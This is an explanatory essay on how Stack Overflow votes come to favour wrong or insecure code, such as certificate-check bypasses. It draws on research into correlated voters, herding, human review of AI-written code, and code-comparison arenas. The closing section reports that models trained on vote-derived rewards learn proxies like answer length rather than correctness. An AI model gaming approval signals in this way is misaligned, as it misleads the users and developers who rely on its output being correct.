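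A Trending order would reduce the delay more. Suppose that a vote loses half its weight every year (an assumption, not Stack Overflow's formula) and that the old answer collected its 200 votes evenly over five years. The replacement would then take the lead in about 13 months. The site has since added a Trending option, but readers have to select it. In February 2022, while the option was still in preparation, Stack Exchange reported that only about 0.25% of visitors clicked the sorting buttons at all. If use has stayed at that level, at most one visitor in 400 benefits. The company also planned an experiment to check that its new sorting menu didn't sharply reduce clicks, but counting clicks can't show whether readers leave with an answer that works.

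Putting the newest answers first would not solve the problem either, because a new answer can repeat old advice, as the answers that drew complaints on their first day show. *Towards Recency Ranking in Community Question Answering* (2017) defines a fresh answer as one whose content is up to date, whatever its posting date.

Stack Overflow has also worked on outdated content in the product it sells to companies for internal questions. According to VentureBeat's *Stack Overflow's content health automatically flags old or inaccurate content*, the software finds material that may be out of date and prompts the relevant staff to update or archive it. The public site depends on volunteers for this work, which an employer can assign to someone. Stack Overflow's *Community products roadmap update November 2025* (2025) lists AI tools, community growth and a rebrand as the quarter's three main areas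 of work on the public site.

Stack Exchange has also proposed version labels for answers, as a user of the rival site Codidact noted. Stack Overflow's staff had earlier told Zhang and colleagues that they were interested in the idea. A label could mark an answer as applying to versions 3 to 5 of a library. Readers using version 6 would then know to look further, and researchers would know which versions to test the answer on before deciding whether its voters had been wrong.

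## Why do many people approve the same wrong answer?

A programmer who tries the certificate code sees that the program, which used to stop with a connection error, now connects. The flaw is in a step that produces no visible output. When a Java program opens an encrypted connection, the server sends its certificate. The program should check that an authority it trusts issued the certificate and that the name on it matches the intended server. Java makes the first check by running a method named checkServerTrusted, which raises an error if the certificate is bad, causing the connection to fail. If the method finishes without an error, Java treats the certificate as good.

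The popular answer replaces this method with an empty one. An empty method can't raise an error, so every certificate passes. Many versions also turn off the name check.

A proper repair takes more work, because the programmer has to add the server's certificate to a file of trusted certificates and make the program load that file. Both repairs remove the error message, and they behave differently only when an impostor is on the network.

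| | Proper repair | "Trust all certificates" |
|---|---|---|
| The real server answers | Connects | Connects |
| An impostor answers with a forged certificate | Refuses | Connects |

Voters normally try only the situation in the first row, so a hundred people can run the code and truthfully report that it works without learning anything about the situation in the second.

### Different reasons for the same upvote

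Meng, Nagy and colleagues read 497 Stack Overflow discussions about Java security for *Secure Coding Practices in Java* (2017). In nine of the eleven discussions about SSL/TLS, the asker had accepted code that bypassed the certificate checks. The comments the researchers collected suggest that people approve insecure code for different reasons.

Some people who approve a wrong answer don't know that they are giving anything up by following it. The clearest case involves Spring Security, a Java library that protects websites against forged requests. In this attack, a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send an instruction, such as a money transfer, to a site where the visitor is logged in. In five discussions, programmers had failures connected with this protection, and each time the accepted answer was to turn it off. One asker was delighted with the result and added, "I have no idea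 why it was enabled by default".

Some voters know an answer is flawed but only need a quick workaround. One programmer defended bypassing certificate checks as "a quick solution for debugging purposes only". That code works for someone testing a program against their own server, and upvoting it isn't a mistake. But Meng and colleagues point out that many of these shortcuts end up in finished products.

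Voters may also be swayed by earlier votes, the author's reputation or how an answer looks. Meng and colleagues mention an asker who accepted an insecure suggestion from a user with a high reputation over a correct fix from someone with a lower one. This case is weak evidence on its own, because the insecure suggestion may also have been easier to use.

People approve the same wrong answer for different reasons, so different remedies are needed. If the page showed the program connecting to an impostor, people who hadn't known about the flaw might change their votes, but people who only wanted to debug would not. Hiding the score would affect only those who follow it. Fischer and colleagues think people voted for the certificate code mainly because it is simple and clears the error. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the posts without asking voters, so we don't know how common each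 reason is.

Information doesn't always change people's minds. In one discussion, commenters warned an asker not to use MD5, an old and broken method of scrambling passwords. The asker replied that MD5 was the strongest of four common methods, when it was the weakest. But people do sometimes choose the better answer. One asker wanted a way around certificate checks but accepted an answer that explained how to fix the problem properly.

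### When a majority is wiser than its members

The case for counting votes has a mathematical form, which the French philosopher Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority is then more likely to be right than a single member, and that its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows. For an odd number of voters *n*, the chance is

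P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*<sup>*k*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick the *k* voters who are right. The same formula shows what happens if each voter is slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

| Number of voters | Majority right if each is right 55% of the time | Majority right if each is right 45% of the time |
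|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Voting magnifies whatever tendency the voters already have. If people judge the safety of the certificate code by whether it connects, most will get it wrong, and adding voters makes a wrong majority more likely. *Pre-screening workers to overcome bias amplification in online labour markets* raises the same worry about reasoning puzzles that have an appealing wrong answer.

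Stack Overflow fits the theorem only loosely, because a question can have many answers and most readers don't vote. The theorem's assumption that votes are independent is a bigger problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never talk to or copy one another can still make the same mistake because they saw the same misleading evidence. In the certificate example, everyone who tried the code saw the same error message disappear.

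Suppose, as an invented example, that the available evidence supports the right answer on 80% of questions, and each voter is right 70% of the time on those. On the other 20% the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right only 30% of the time. Voters don't copy each other. Overall, a single voter is right 62% of the time, and if votes were fully independent, a majority of 101 such voters would be right more than 99% of the time. But the majority is right only about 80% of the time, and even a million voters would do no better, because the majority is almost always wrong on the questions with misleading evidence.

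The example follows a newer version of the theorem, which the encyclopedia also describes. This version assumes that voters are independent given the evidence they share, and that this evidence helps them more often than it misleads them. Larger groups are still more reliable on average, but their accuracy levels off at the share of questions on which the evidence helps, plus half the share on which it neither helps nor misleads.

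### How much are 101 votes worth?

Statisticians often describe this kind of dependence with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if knowing that one voter is right tells us nothing about another, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. When every pair of voters has the same correlation, *n* votes carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The reason is that correlation makes the share of correct votes vary more from question to question, and the formula gives the number of independent voters whose share would vary as much. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, made the general point about experts' estimates decades ago.

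With a correlation of only 0.1, 101 votes count as 101/11, or about nine, independent votes, and 1,001 votes count as just under ten. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) shows that a group with a fixed correlation ρ is never equivalent to more than 1/ρ independent voters, however large it becomes. In the invented example with good and misleading evidence, the correlation is 0.11, so the 101 voters were equivalent to eight or nine independent voters, even though none of them copied anyone.

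For voters who are each right 55% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 between votes reduces the accuracy of a 101-person majority from 84% to roughly 62%. Accuracy can fall further, depending on where the correlation comes from. If each of the 100 later voters has a 32% chance of copying the first voter and otherwise decides alone, any two of them also have a correlation of about 0.1 (0.32 squared). But the majority is then right only 55% of the time, the same as the first voter alone, because the copied votes almost always decide the result.

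None of these studies measured how correlated Stack Overflow voters' errors are, but researchers have measured this among AI models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers or model families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The majority was right on 72% of the 1,000 items, while the majority of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Even their unanimous answers were right only 91% of the time.

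This study treated the majority label of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the shared errors may be cases where the models read a sentence differently from most humans. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result for judges comparing pairs of AI outputs. Ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and changing the model family, the style of the instructions or the random seed used in training did not eliminate the shared errors.

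Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining the votes, such as giving accurate judges more weight. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one, even when they could use the correct answers. Discussion doesn't necessarily help either. Bertalanič and Fortuna let up to 30 copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. On a set of arithmetic problems, the copies corrected more answers than they made wrong, but the team did no better than when each copy reconsidered its own answer alone.

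More votes help when the new voters have evidence that the earlier ones lacked. For example, if one voter has already run certificate-checking code against the real server, a second who repeats that test adds almost nothing. Someone who tests the code with a forged certificate could settle the question, because the code should reject it. If new voters only repeat a check that can't reveal the flaw, their votes make the wrong answer look better supported and make it harder to outvote later.

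### Do people follow the score?

Copying would make all this worse, but the evidence on how much people copy seems contradictory. *The impact of surface features on choice of (in)secure answers* (Van der Linden, Williams and colleagues, 2022) studied people who read a Stack Overflow discussion without taking part in it. In an experiment, the researchers varied how much explanation an answer had, its score, whether it was marked as accepted and whether its code was secure, then looked at which answers the 1,188 participants chose and why.

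The amount of explanation affected people's choices (p < 0.01), but the score and the accepted mark had no significant effect (p > 0.05). The participants' reasons suggest that many inferred from an answer's appearance that its author knew what they were doing. Van der Linden and colleagues link this to correspondence bias, the tendency to attribute what we see to someone's character or ability and overlook the circumstances. A long explanation of the certificate code could therefore make the code more attractive without making it safer.

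Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, found that earlier ratings sway people. In a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments on a news site similar to Reddit, they gave randomly chosen comments an artificial initial up or down rating. Random assignment matters because good comments attract both early and late upvotes, so a link between the two doesn't show that one causes the other.

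An artificial upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Artificial downvotes had no such lasting effect because they drew enough corrective upvotes to cancel out the further downvotes. Taylor (2013) writes in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, his own summary of the research, that the artificial ratings led more people to vote in general, but that at least part of the effect came from people changing their opinions.

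Both findings can be true, partly because the participants were doing different things. On the news site, people were rating opinions, which they couldn't test, and voting took only a click. Van der Linden's participants were choosing code, and they could use the code and its explanation to decide. Herding also depends on the topic. According to MIT News, upward herding appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in IT, economics, general news or "fun". IT is the closest of these to Stack Overflow, so on this point the results of the two experiments agree.

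The experiments also differ in how small an effect they could detect. If 5% of viewers would normally upvote a comment, a 32% increase raises that to 6.6%, a change of 1.6 percentage points. With 1,188 people split into two equal groups and choosing between two equally attractive answers, a difference of up to about 6 points could be due to chance. Van der Linden and colleagues' result makes a large effect of the score unlikely but does not rule out a small one, and small effects can add up over hundreds of votes.

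*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) found that earlier votes on Stack Exchange sites influence later ones, though less than a simple comparison suggests. The study used instrumental variables, a technique that relies on something that changes an answer's early votes but is unrelated to its quality, so that any later difference must come from the votes. An ordinary regression overstated the influence of early votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3. It understated the effect of an author's gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2 and the effect of an answer's position on the page by a factor of up to 1.9.

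Votes also influence people by changing the order of answers. A reader who ignores the scores may still start with the highest-scored answer because it appears at the top of the page. *The Myopia of Crowds*, which covers 250 Stack Exchange communities, suggests that users don't evaluate all the available answers. If so, an inflated score can affect which answers people read, and they may then choose among those based on the explanations.

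The resulting choices seem to affect the code people write. In a laboratory study with 54 Android developers, *You Get Where You're Looking for* found that those who could use only Stack Overflow wrote significantly less secure code than those who could use only the official documentation or only books. The study doesn't show whether scores, explanations or the supply of insecure answers caused the difference.

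### Can voters' predictions reveal a shared mistake?

Sometimes a few members of a crowd know the right answer and the rest outvote them. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find that minority without knowing the answer in advance. Each person gives an answer and predicts what percentage of other people will agree with it. The method then selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted on average.

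The main example in "A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem" is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because it is the state's best-known city, but the capital is Harrisburg. In a hypothetical group of 100, 65 people say yes and expect 85% of the group to agree. The other 35 say no, but they know that Philadelphia is a natural guess, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is (65 × 85 + 35 × 70)/100, or about 80% yes. "No" is therefore surprisingly popular, with 35% of the votes instead of the predicted 20%.

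Suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania, and 60% would say yes if it were not. People know both figures but aren't certain whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. Only 60% do, which is below the average prediction, so "no" is more popular than predicted and wins. Weighting votes by confidence would not have worked, because in the experiment people who said yes were about as confident as those who said no.

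Prelec and colleagues prove that, for a question with two options, the correct answer always gets more votes than people predict. The proof assumes an unlimited number of respondents who reason perfectly from their evidence, know how the votes would split whichever answer was correct, and do not all vote for the correct answer. Real respondents don't meet these assumptions, but choosing the answer that got more votes than predicted still produced 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote in tests on 490 items, which included state capitals, trivia, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. Errors fell by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for trivia, where people mostly predicted a fairly even split.

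To apply this to the certificate code, we would have to ask whether the code is safe to use in a finished product. If we asked whether it removed the error, "yes" would be both the popular and the true answer. Suppose that 30 of 100 readers know about the flaw, say that the code is unsafe and correctly predict that 70% will call it safe. The other 70 see no problem and expect 90% to call it safe. On average, readers predict that 84% will call the code safe, but only 70% do, so the method correctly selects "unsafe".

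But suppose that only three of 100 readers know about the flaw, and that they correctly predict that 97% will call the code safe. The method then works only if the other 97 predict, on average, that more than 97% will agree with them. If they all predict 99%, it works. If seven of them find the prediction too hard and guess 50%, their group's average falls to about 95.5%. "Safe" then gets more votes than predicted, and the method selects the wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that uninformative guesses push the result towards the majority opinion, and a handful of them is enough to change it when so few voters are informed.

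It is unclear how many of the certificate code's readers knew about the flaw. Most of the near-identical copies that Fischer and colleagues examined had no warning, which suggests that informed readers were either rare or silent. We can't determine which from Stack Overflow's votes, because the site doesn't ask voters what they expect others to think, and people who know about a flaw may leave without voting. The method also can't find an informed minority if nobody in the group knows about the flaw. Testing the certificate code once with a forged certificate would be easier and more reliable than asking a hundred people two questions each.

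## Can people spot errors in code written by AI, and does running it help?

Code from an AI model often has a single reader, who decides within minutes whether to use it, without the votes and warning comments that a Stack Overflow answer can collect over years.

When ChatGPT was new, researchers gave it 517 questions from Stack Overflow and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers. People in their user study still preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, because the answers were thorough and well written, and overlooked the incorrect information 39% of the time. The 52% is now only of historical interest because much better models have replaced that one, but the 39% is still relevant because it measures how well people spot errors. In two experiments from 2026, programmers missed at least half of the errors in the material researchers gave them.

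### Thirty-six programmers and a coding agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people working with a coding agent, an AI system that writes and edits code by itself once given a task. Each participant did six short Python tasks, such as adding up the bills of a club's members. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a silent defect but still passed the checks that participants had to run before submitting their work. In the last two, it failed those checks, and a comment pointed to the problem.

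The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic behaviour. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. They handed in the other 43 with the error still there, a false approval rate of 61%. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

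| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Left people out of their second class | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.08 |
| Find each machine's current status | Kept the first reading in the file, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.00 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Kept a person's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.27 |
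| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.83 |
| Add up members' bills | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.50 |

The billing error appears when someone enters a charge and an equal refund, because the total should be zero. A person can find the error in the class times only by thinking of a class that starts at the exact minute another ends. Participants were almost as confident about the class-time program as about the billing program, although only one of the 12 had fixed the class-time error.

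The 61% isn't a general rate at which programmers miss silent defects, because results varied so much between tasks and the researchers chose the six defects it averages. Six subtler defects would have given a higher figure. Dissanayake and colleagues also don't report how often people "corrected" code that was already right, so we can't compare how often people approved faulty code with how often they approved correct code.

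### Where the checking went wrong

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But in 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to "check" its work. As with testing the certificate code against the real server, the result would look the same with or without the defect.

In 40 cases, participants checked for a risk specific to the task. Five of these checks targeted the wrong risk, and the other 35 produced evidence of the defect. In those 35 cases, participants overlooked what the evidence meant in five, recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four, and repaired it in 26. They made two more successful repairs without a targeted check.

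Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so we can't conclude that another five minutes of checking would have exposed the other defects. People spent an average of 8.7 minutes on the class-times task, longer than on the billing task, but nearly all of them missed the error.

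People had a better sense of how hard they had checked than of whether the code was right. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they resolved. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart activity but found no reliable sign in these recordings that someone was about to miss a defect.

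### Does a warning make people more careful?

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They resolved 18 of 35 silent defects (51.4%) in the second round, up from 10 of 36 (27.8%) in the first. They recognised the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%, although they were no more likely to do extra checks. Their mean confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

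The feedback probably contributed to this improvement. One participant who had expected to pass all three tasks failed one and began to suspect "a trap in the questions". But everyone received feedback, so there was no comparison group, and practice on the three tasks could also have helped. A third of the programs in the experiment contained a trap, so participants also had more reason to stay suspicious than a programmer whose agent has been right 50 times in a row.

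Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people check the next program more carefully. Overall it made no difference. Participants resolved about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. But the timing seemed to matter, since they resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the failure and one of 11 when a correct program came in between.

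The researchers suggest that a failure puts people on their guard and that a single success makes them relax again. The difference remained significant after they adjusted for task difficulty (p = 0.02), but the 11 cases came from only six people, and the researchers call the evidence suggestive. If the effect of the warning had simply worn off, we would also expect people to return to the usual rate of about 39%, not fall to 9%, so chance probably explains part of the drop.

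### How much does expertise help?

Participants who rated themselves as better Python programmers resolved more silent defects. Beginners resolved 16.7% (two of 12), intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1% (eight of 14). There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the overall link between skill and success was only just significant (p = 0.041). Even the advanced programmers submitted six of their 14 silently defective programs without successfully repairing them. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

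Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found no such benefit from experience. Their 86 participants, two-thirds of them professional developers, judged AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that raise an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. Some researchers hope that people will be able to review a few assertions instead of a whole program. The assertions would check the program, and the reviewer would have to decide whether the assertions are right.

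Participants approved 74% of the correct assertions (the true approval rate) and 51% of the incorrect ones (the false approval rate). If half of a set of assertions are correct, approval raises the chance that a given one is correct from 50% to only 59%. If 90% are correct, approval raises it from 90% to 93%. Participants' average confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, whether they were right or wrong.

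Participants' accuracy in judging correct and incorrect assertions differed most for a function that lists the items two lists have in common, each item once. Given the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. The incorrect assertion gave [1, 1] as the expected result, so a correct program would have failed it. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion noticed the error, while 92% of those who saw the correct version approved it. Participants did not approve every assertion, however. For a function that matches brackets, only 18% recognised the correct assertion as correct.

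Ten other programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. When they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had usually worked through an example that broke it. But in most cases they looked for that example because they already doubted the assertion. An error that looks plausible raises no doubt, so people are less likely to try the input that would expose it. Participants in the main experiment spent 97 seconds on average when they accepted an incorrect assertion and 123 seconds when they caught one.

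The two experiments may have produced different results on expertise because their participants did different tasks. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had to find and repair the defect, and beginners are at a disadvantage in both. Kaufman and colleagues asked only for a verdict, and most of their participants already knew Python reasonably well, which makes an effect of skill harder to detect. Neither study had many participants at the extremes of skill. Skill probably helps to some extent, but hiring experienced reviewers is unlikely to bring the false approval rate close to zero.

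People who can't read code at all are at the other end of the range. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of data analyses by an AI model. Every task included a note that the AI often made mistakes, and the top three participants received a bonus worth 75% of their basic pay. Participants did not reliably find any of the flaws, and everyone missed some of the serious ones. Spotting many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. For example, most participants didn't notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales had ignored holidays. They were better at finding mistakes in what the analyses contained than at noticing what had been left out.

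A second group of 18 saw the same kind of analysis broken into clearly separated steps. One task asked the AI to find the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tried only $1,000. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps caught this, compared with five of ten in the first survey. When each step also came with two alternative methods, four of nine caught it. The groups are tiny, but extra information seems able to distract people from a simple flaw.

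Kaufman and colleagues found something similar when they added comments explaining the assertions. On average, the comments did not improve people's judgements. When comments left out part of what the assertion required, people were 54% accurate, compared with 63% when there was no comment, and they were also more confident. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with complete comments. Lower accuracy combined with higher confidence is still worrying, because Van der Linden and colleagues found that people choose Stack Overflow answers partly for their explanations, and AI models can write a fluent explanation for any piece of code.

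### What running the code adds

Running a program shows how it behaves, but only on the inputs that someone tries. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reports conflicting findings from earlier studies of people who program as part of another job. One study found that checking the results by eye worked, and another found that it made people overconfident in wrong results.

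To make observation easier, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) built an editor that continuously shows values from the running program next to the code, described in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*. Eight participants used it, and nine used the same editor with an ordinary "run" button. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the AI's five suggestions did this correctly.

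Three of the nine people with the run button handed in a wrong program without realising it. One of them never ran it. The other two ran a single suggestion on the example provided and didn't notice that the example contained a tie. One of those two had also relied on an incorrect code comment that ties were settled alphabetically. On a second task, three people in this group ran out of time before they could work out which suggestions were right. Nobody with the live display had either problem. With 17 participants, the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.206), so the study is more useful for showing how people who run code can still miss an error.

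Another approach is to have the AI propose tests and ask the user whether the expected results are right. Participants in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) were significantly better at judging AI-written code when they saw such tests. On one task, three people without the tests each picked a different suggestion as correct. Two of them had written their own tests, but none revealed the bug. However, the proposed tests were sometimes wrong, and in one version of the tool, a user who misjudged a test would no longer see any of the correct programs.

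Both tools seem to help by showing people evidence they wouldn't have looked for, whereas the run button shows only what they think to check. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* could run the code as often as they liked but still missed most of the silent defects.

### Voting after running both programs

BigCodeArena is a public website where people compare code written by AI and can see it run before voting. A user asks for a program, and two anonymous AI models each write one. The site runs both and shows the results side by side only when both are ready, so that a faster model has no advantage. The user can click through the programs, edit the code and then vote for one of them, for a tie or for "both bad". Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, collected more than 14,000 conversations about code with ten models. They kept 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two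 rounds and in which the code had run.

To test the quality of the votes, two experienced programmers judged 470 of these comparisons again. They did not see the original votes, had to run all the code, and had up to ten minutes for each comparison. One agreed with the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0%. The two experts agreed with each other 83.2% of the time. The reported kappa values, which correct for chance, imply that people voting at random with the same overall mix of choices would have agreed about half the time. So the voters agreed with the experts much more often than chance would produce, and about as often as the experts agreed with each other.

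Zhuo and colleagues present this as evidence that the votes are of high quality, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure preference, but it doesn't show how often the preferred program was correct. Suppose that two models each write a page for booking theatre seats. The first page looks better but sells the last seat twice if two people click at the same moment. The second is plain but prevents the double sale. A voter and an expert who each try the pages alone will both prefer the first, and neither will see the error because it only appears with two users. Disagreement is equally hard to interpret. Most of the remaining disagreements arose when both programs ran but handled inputs, error messages or user interaction differently, and someone who prefers the simpler design hasn't made a mistake.

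Most voters are also unlikely to have looked for rare cases. In 5,557 recorded sessions with running programs, 72% of the interactions lasted 30 seconds or less, and only 5.5% lasted more than two minutes. These figures exclude time spent reading the code. Half a minute is rarely long enough to test a booking system, though it may be enough to judge a drawing of a rose.

The study had no comparison group that voted without running the programs, so we don't know whether running them changed people's votes. Zhuo and colleagues did make this comparison with AI models as judges. GPT-4o matched the human vote in 63.8% of cases when it was shown the results of running the code, up from 54.6% without them. Most other models also improved, though one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. This is good evidence that voters respond to what they see on the screen, but it is not evidence that running the code helps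 anyone choose the correct program, because the human votes served as the ground truth.

Zhuo and colleagues compared BigCodeArena's ranking of models, which is based on users' votes, with other rankings. They used a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.68 with a ranking based on votes about coding answers on another site, and 0.43 with BigCodeBench, which scores models by running tests on their Python code. Voters on different sites therefore seem to agree with each other more than with the tests. This is weak evidence, because the comparisons included at most ten models and BigCodeArena covers many tasks, such as games and web pages, that the tests leave out.

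### How many votes would be enough?

Part of the gap between votes and tests may be noise. When two models are nearly equal in voters' eyes, a small number of votes can easily put the wrong one ahead. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many votes it takes to avoid this. Let δ be the distance between the share of voters who prefer one model and 50%. To have a 90% chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a study needs about

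*n* ≈ 2.63 / δ²

votes, not counting ties. The 2.63 comes from (1.96 + 1.28)² / 4, where 1.96 is the cut-off for the 5% risk and 1.28 the one for the 90% chance. If 60% of voters prefer one model, δ is 0.1 and 263 votes are enough. At 56% the study needs about 731, and at 51% it needs 26,300. Halving the difference quadruples the number of votes.

Lee applied this to BigCodeArena and found that 41% of model pairs had a split of 60–40 or closer. The median δ among these close pairs was 0.049, for which the formula gives about 1,100 votes (Lee reports 1,364, which does not match the formula). BigCodeArena had roughly a hundred votes or fewer per pair, so the lack of a clear winner between two such models is weak evidence that they are equally good.

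Lee takes the 41% as a sign that code remains hard to judge even when people can run it, because only 17.6% of pairs were close on Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing AI answers of all kinds. The comparison is weak because the Chatbot Arena figure includes only pairs with at least 200 votes, while the BigCodeArena figure includes pairs with as few as ten. With ten votes, chance alone would typically move a model's observed share of the votes by about 16 percentage points. The models on BigCodeArena may also have been closer in ability.

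The formula assumes independent votes, and for a δ of 0.05 it requires about 1,050 of them. If the correlation between votes were only 0.001, no crowd would be large enough, because its votes would never be equivalent to more than 1,000 independent ones. Lee found almost no correlation on Chatbot Arena, mainly because nearly every vote concerned a different question. Comparing two models there is therefore an easier statistical problem than judging a single Stack Overflow answer, where everyone looks at the same code.

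Even unlimited votes would only show which model people prefer, and that model could still write a booking page that sells the same seat twice.

### What do people reward besides correctness?

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-IF*, investigated what else influences people's votes about code. They suspected that users care about how well a model follows instructions that don't affect whether the program works, such as keeping lines under 79 characters or documenting the code in a certain format. They wrote 30 such instructions, each with an automatic check, and added them to two existing collections of programming problems, one of everyday tasks and one of contest puzzles. They then gave 31 models separate scores for passing the original tests and for following an added instruction.

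To compare these scores with human preference, they used ratings from LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena, based on more than 800,000 votes about coding. They combined the two scores as

α × (instruction-following) + (1 − α) × (correctness)

and tried different values of α between 0 and 1. For everyday tasks, the combined score matched the human ratings best at α = 0.4 when they used Pearson correlation, which takes account of the size of the differences between models. With Spearman correlation, which uses only their order, the best value was 0.7. The results for contest puzzles were similar. In every case, a mixture predicted the ratings better than either score alone.

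When Zhong and colleagues used one score at a time, instruction-following predicted the order of the ratings better for everyday tasks, and correctness predicted it better for contest puzzles. They conclude that users value instruction-following more in everyday programming and correctness more in competitions. But both comparisons used the same ratings and differed only in the problems used to score the models. The contest tests may instead be better at separating strong models from weak ones.

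Zhong and colleagues chose an α of 0.4 because it gave the closest match with the ratings. The best value depends on how widely each score varies between models, so 0.4 doesn't mean that 40% of people's preference depends on instructions. The voters mostly asked their own questions and never saw the 30 instructions. The study therefore can't show why anyone voted as they did, but it does suggest that a model can gain approval through qualities that correctness tests leave out.

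Those qualities can come at the expense of correctness. When Zhong and colleagues added five instructions to the everyday tasks, the models' success rate on the original tests fell by an average of 5.8% if the instructions came all at once and by 9.3% if they came one at a time. But giving the instructions one at a time produced code that followed more of them.

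## What happens when an AI system is trained on approval?

AI developers have used votes from Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow, as training data since at least 2021. That year, researchers at Anthropic used the votes to train a model to predict which of two texts people would prefer. Paying people for millions of comparisons is expensive, and Stack Exchange users had already provided them for free by voting.

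### How votes became training data

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, gave each answer a number:

log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker had accepted the answer.

Answers with a negative vote count got a score of −1. For each question, the researchers picked two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. This gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

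Under this formula, an accepted mark is worth about as much as doubling the votes. The formula does not depend on whether the code is correct. In the 2019 study by Fischer and colleagues, insecure answers had an average score of 14 and secure ones an average of 5. Two answers with those scores would get a 4 and a 3. If they were on the same page and the asker had accepted neither, training on the pair would teach the model to prefer the insecure one. If the asker had accepted the secure one, both would get a 4 and the researchers would not have paired them.

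Askell and colleagues used the votes only as a first stage, before training on smaller sets of human judgements. A model trained only to pick the preferred text did poorly when they moved it to other tasks, and they suspected that it was learning trivial features such as length.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined the effect of answer length more closely. The researchers trained a reward model on 100,000 pairs of Stack Exchange answers labelled by upvotes, then used it to train a small language model. The model's average answer grew from 203 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 257. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, 53% of the gain in reward remained, and the rest came from longer answers.

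They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to 250 tokens long. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 59% of the time, compared with 58% for the model trained on votes. The judges may have favoured long answers, and the study did not check whether the answers were correct. But the result suggests that a model can gain approval in this kind of test without learning anything about programming.

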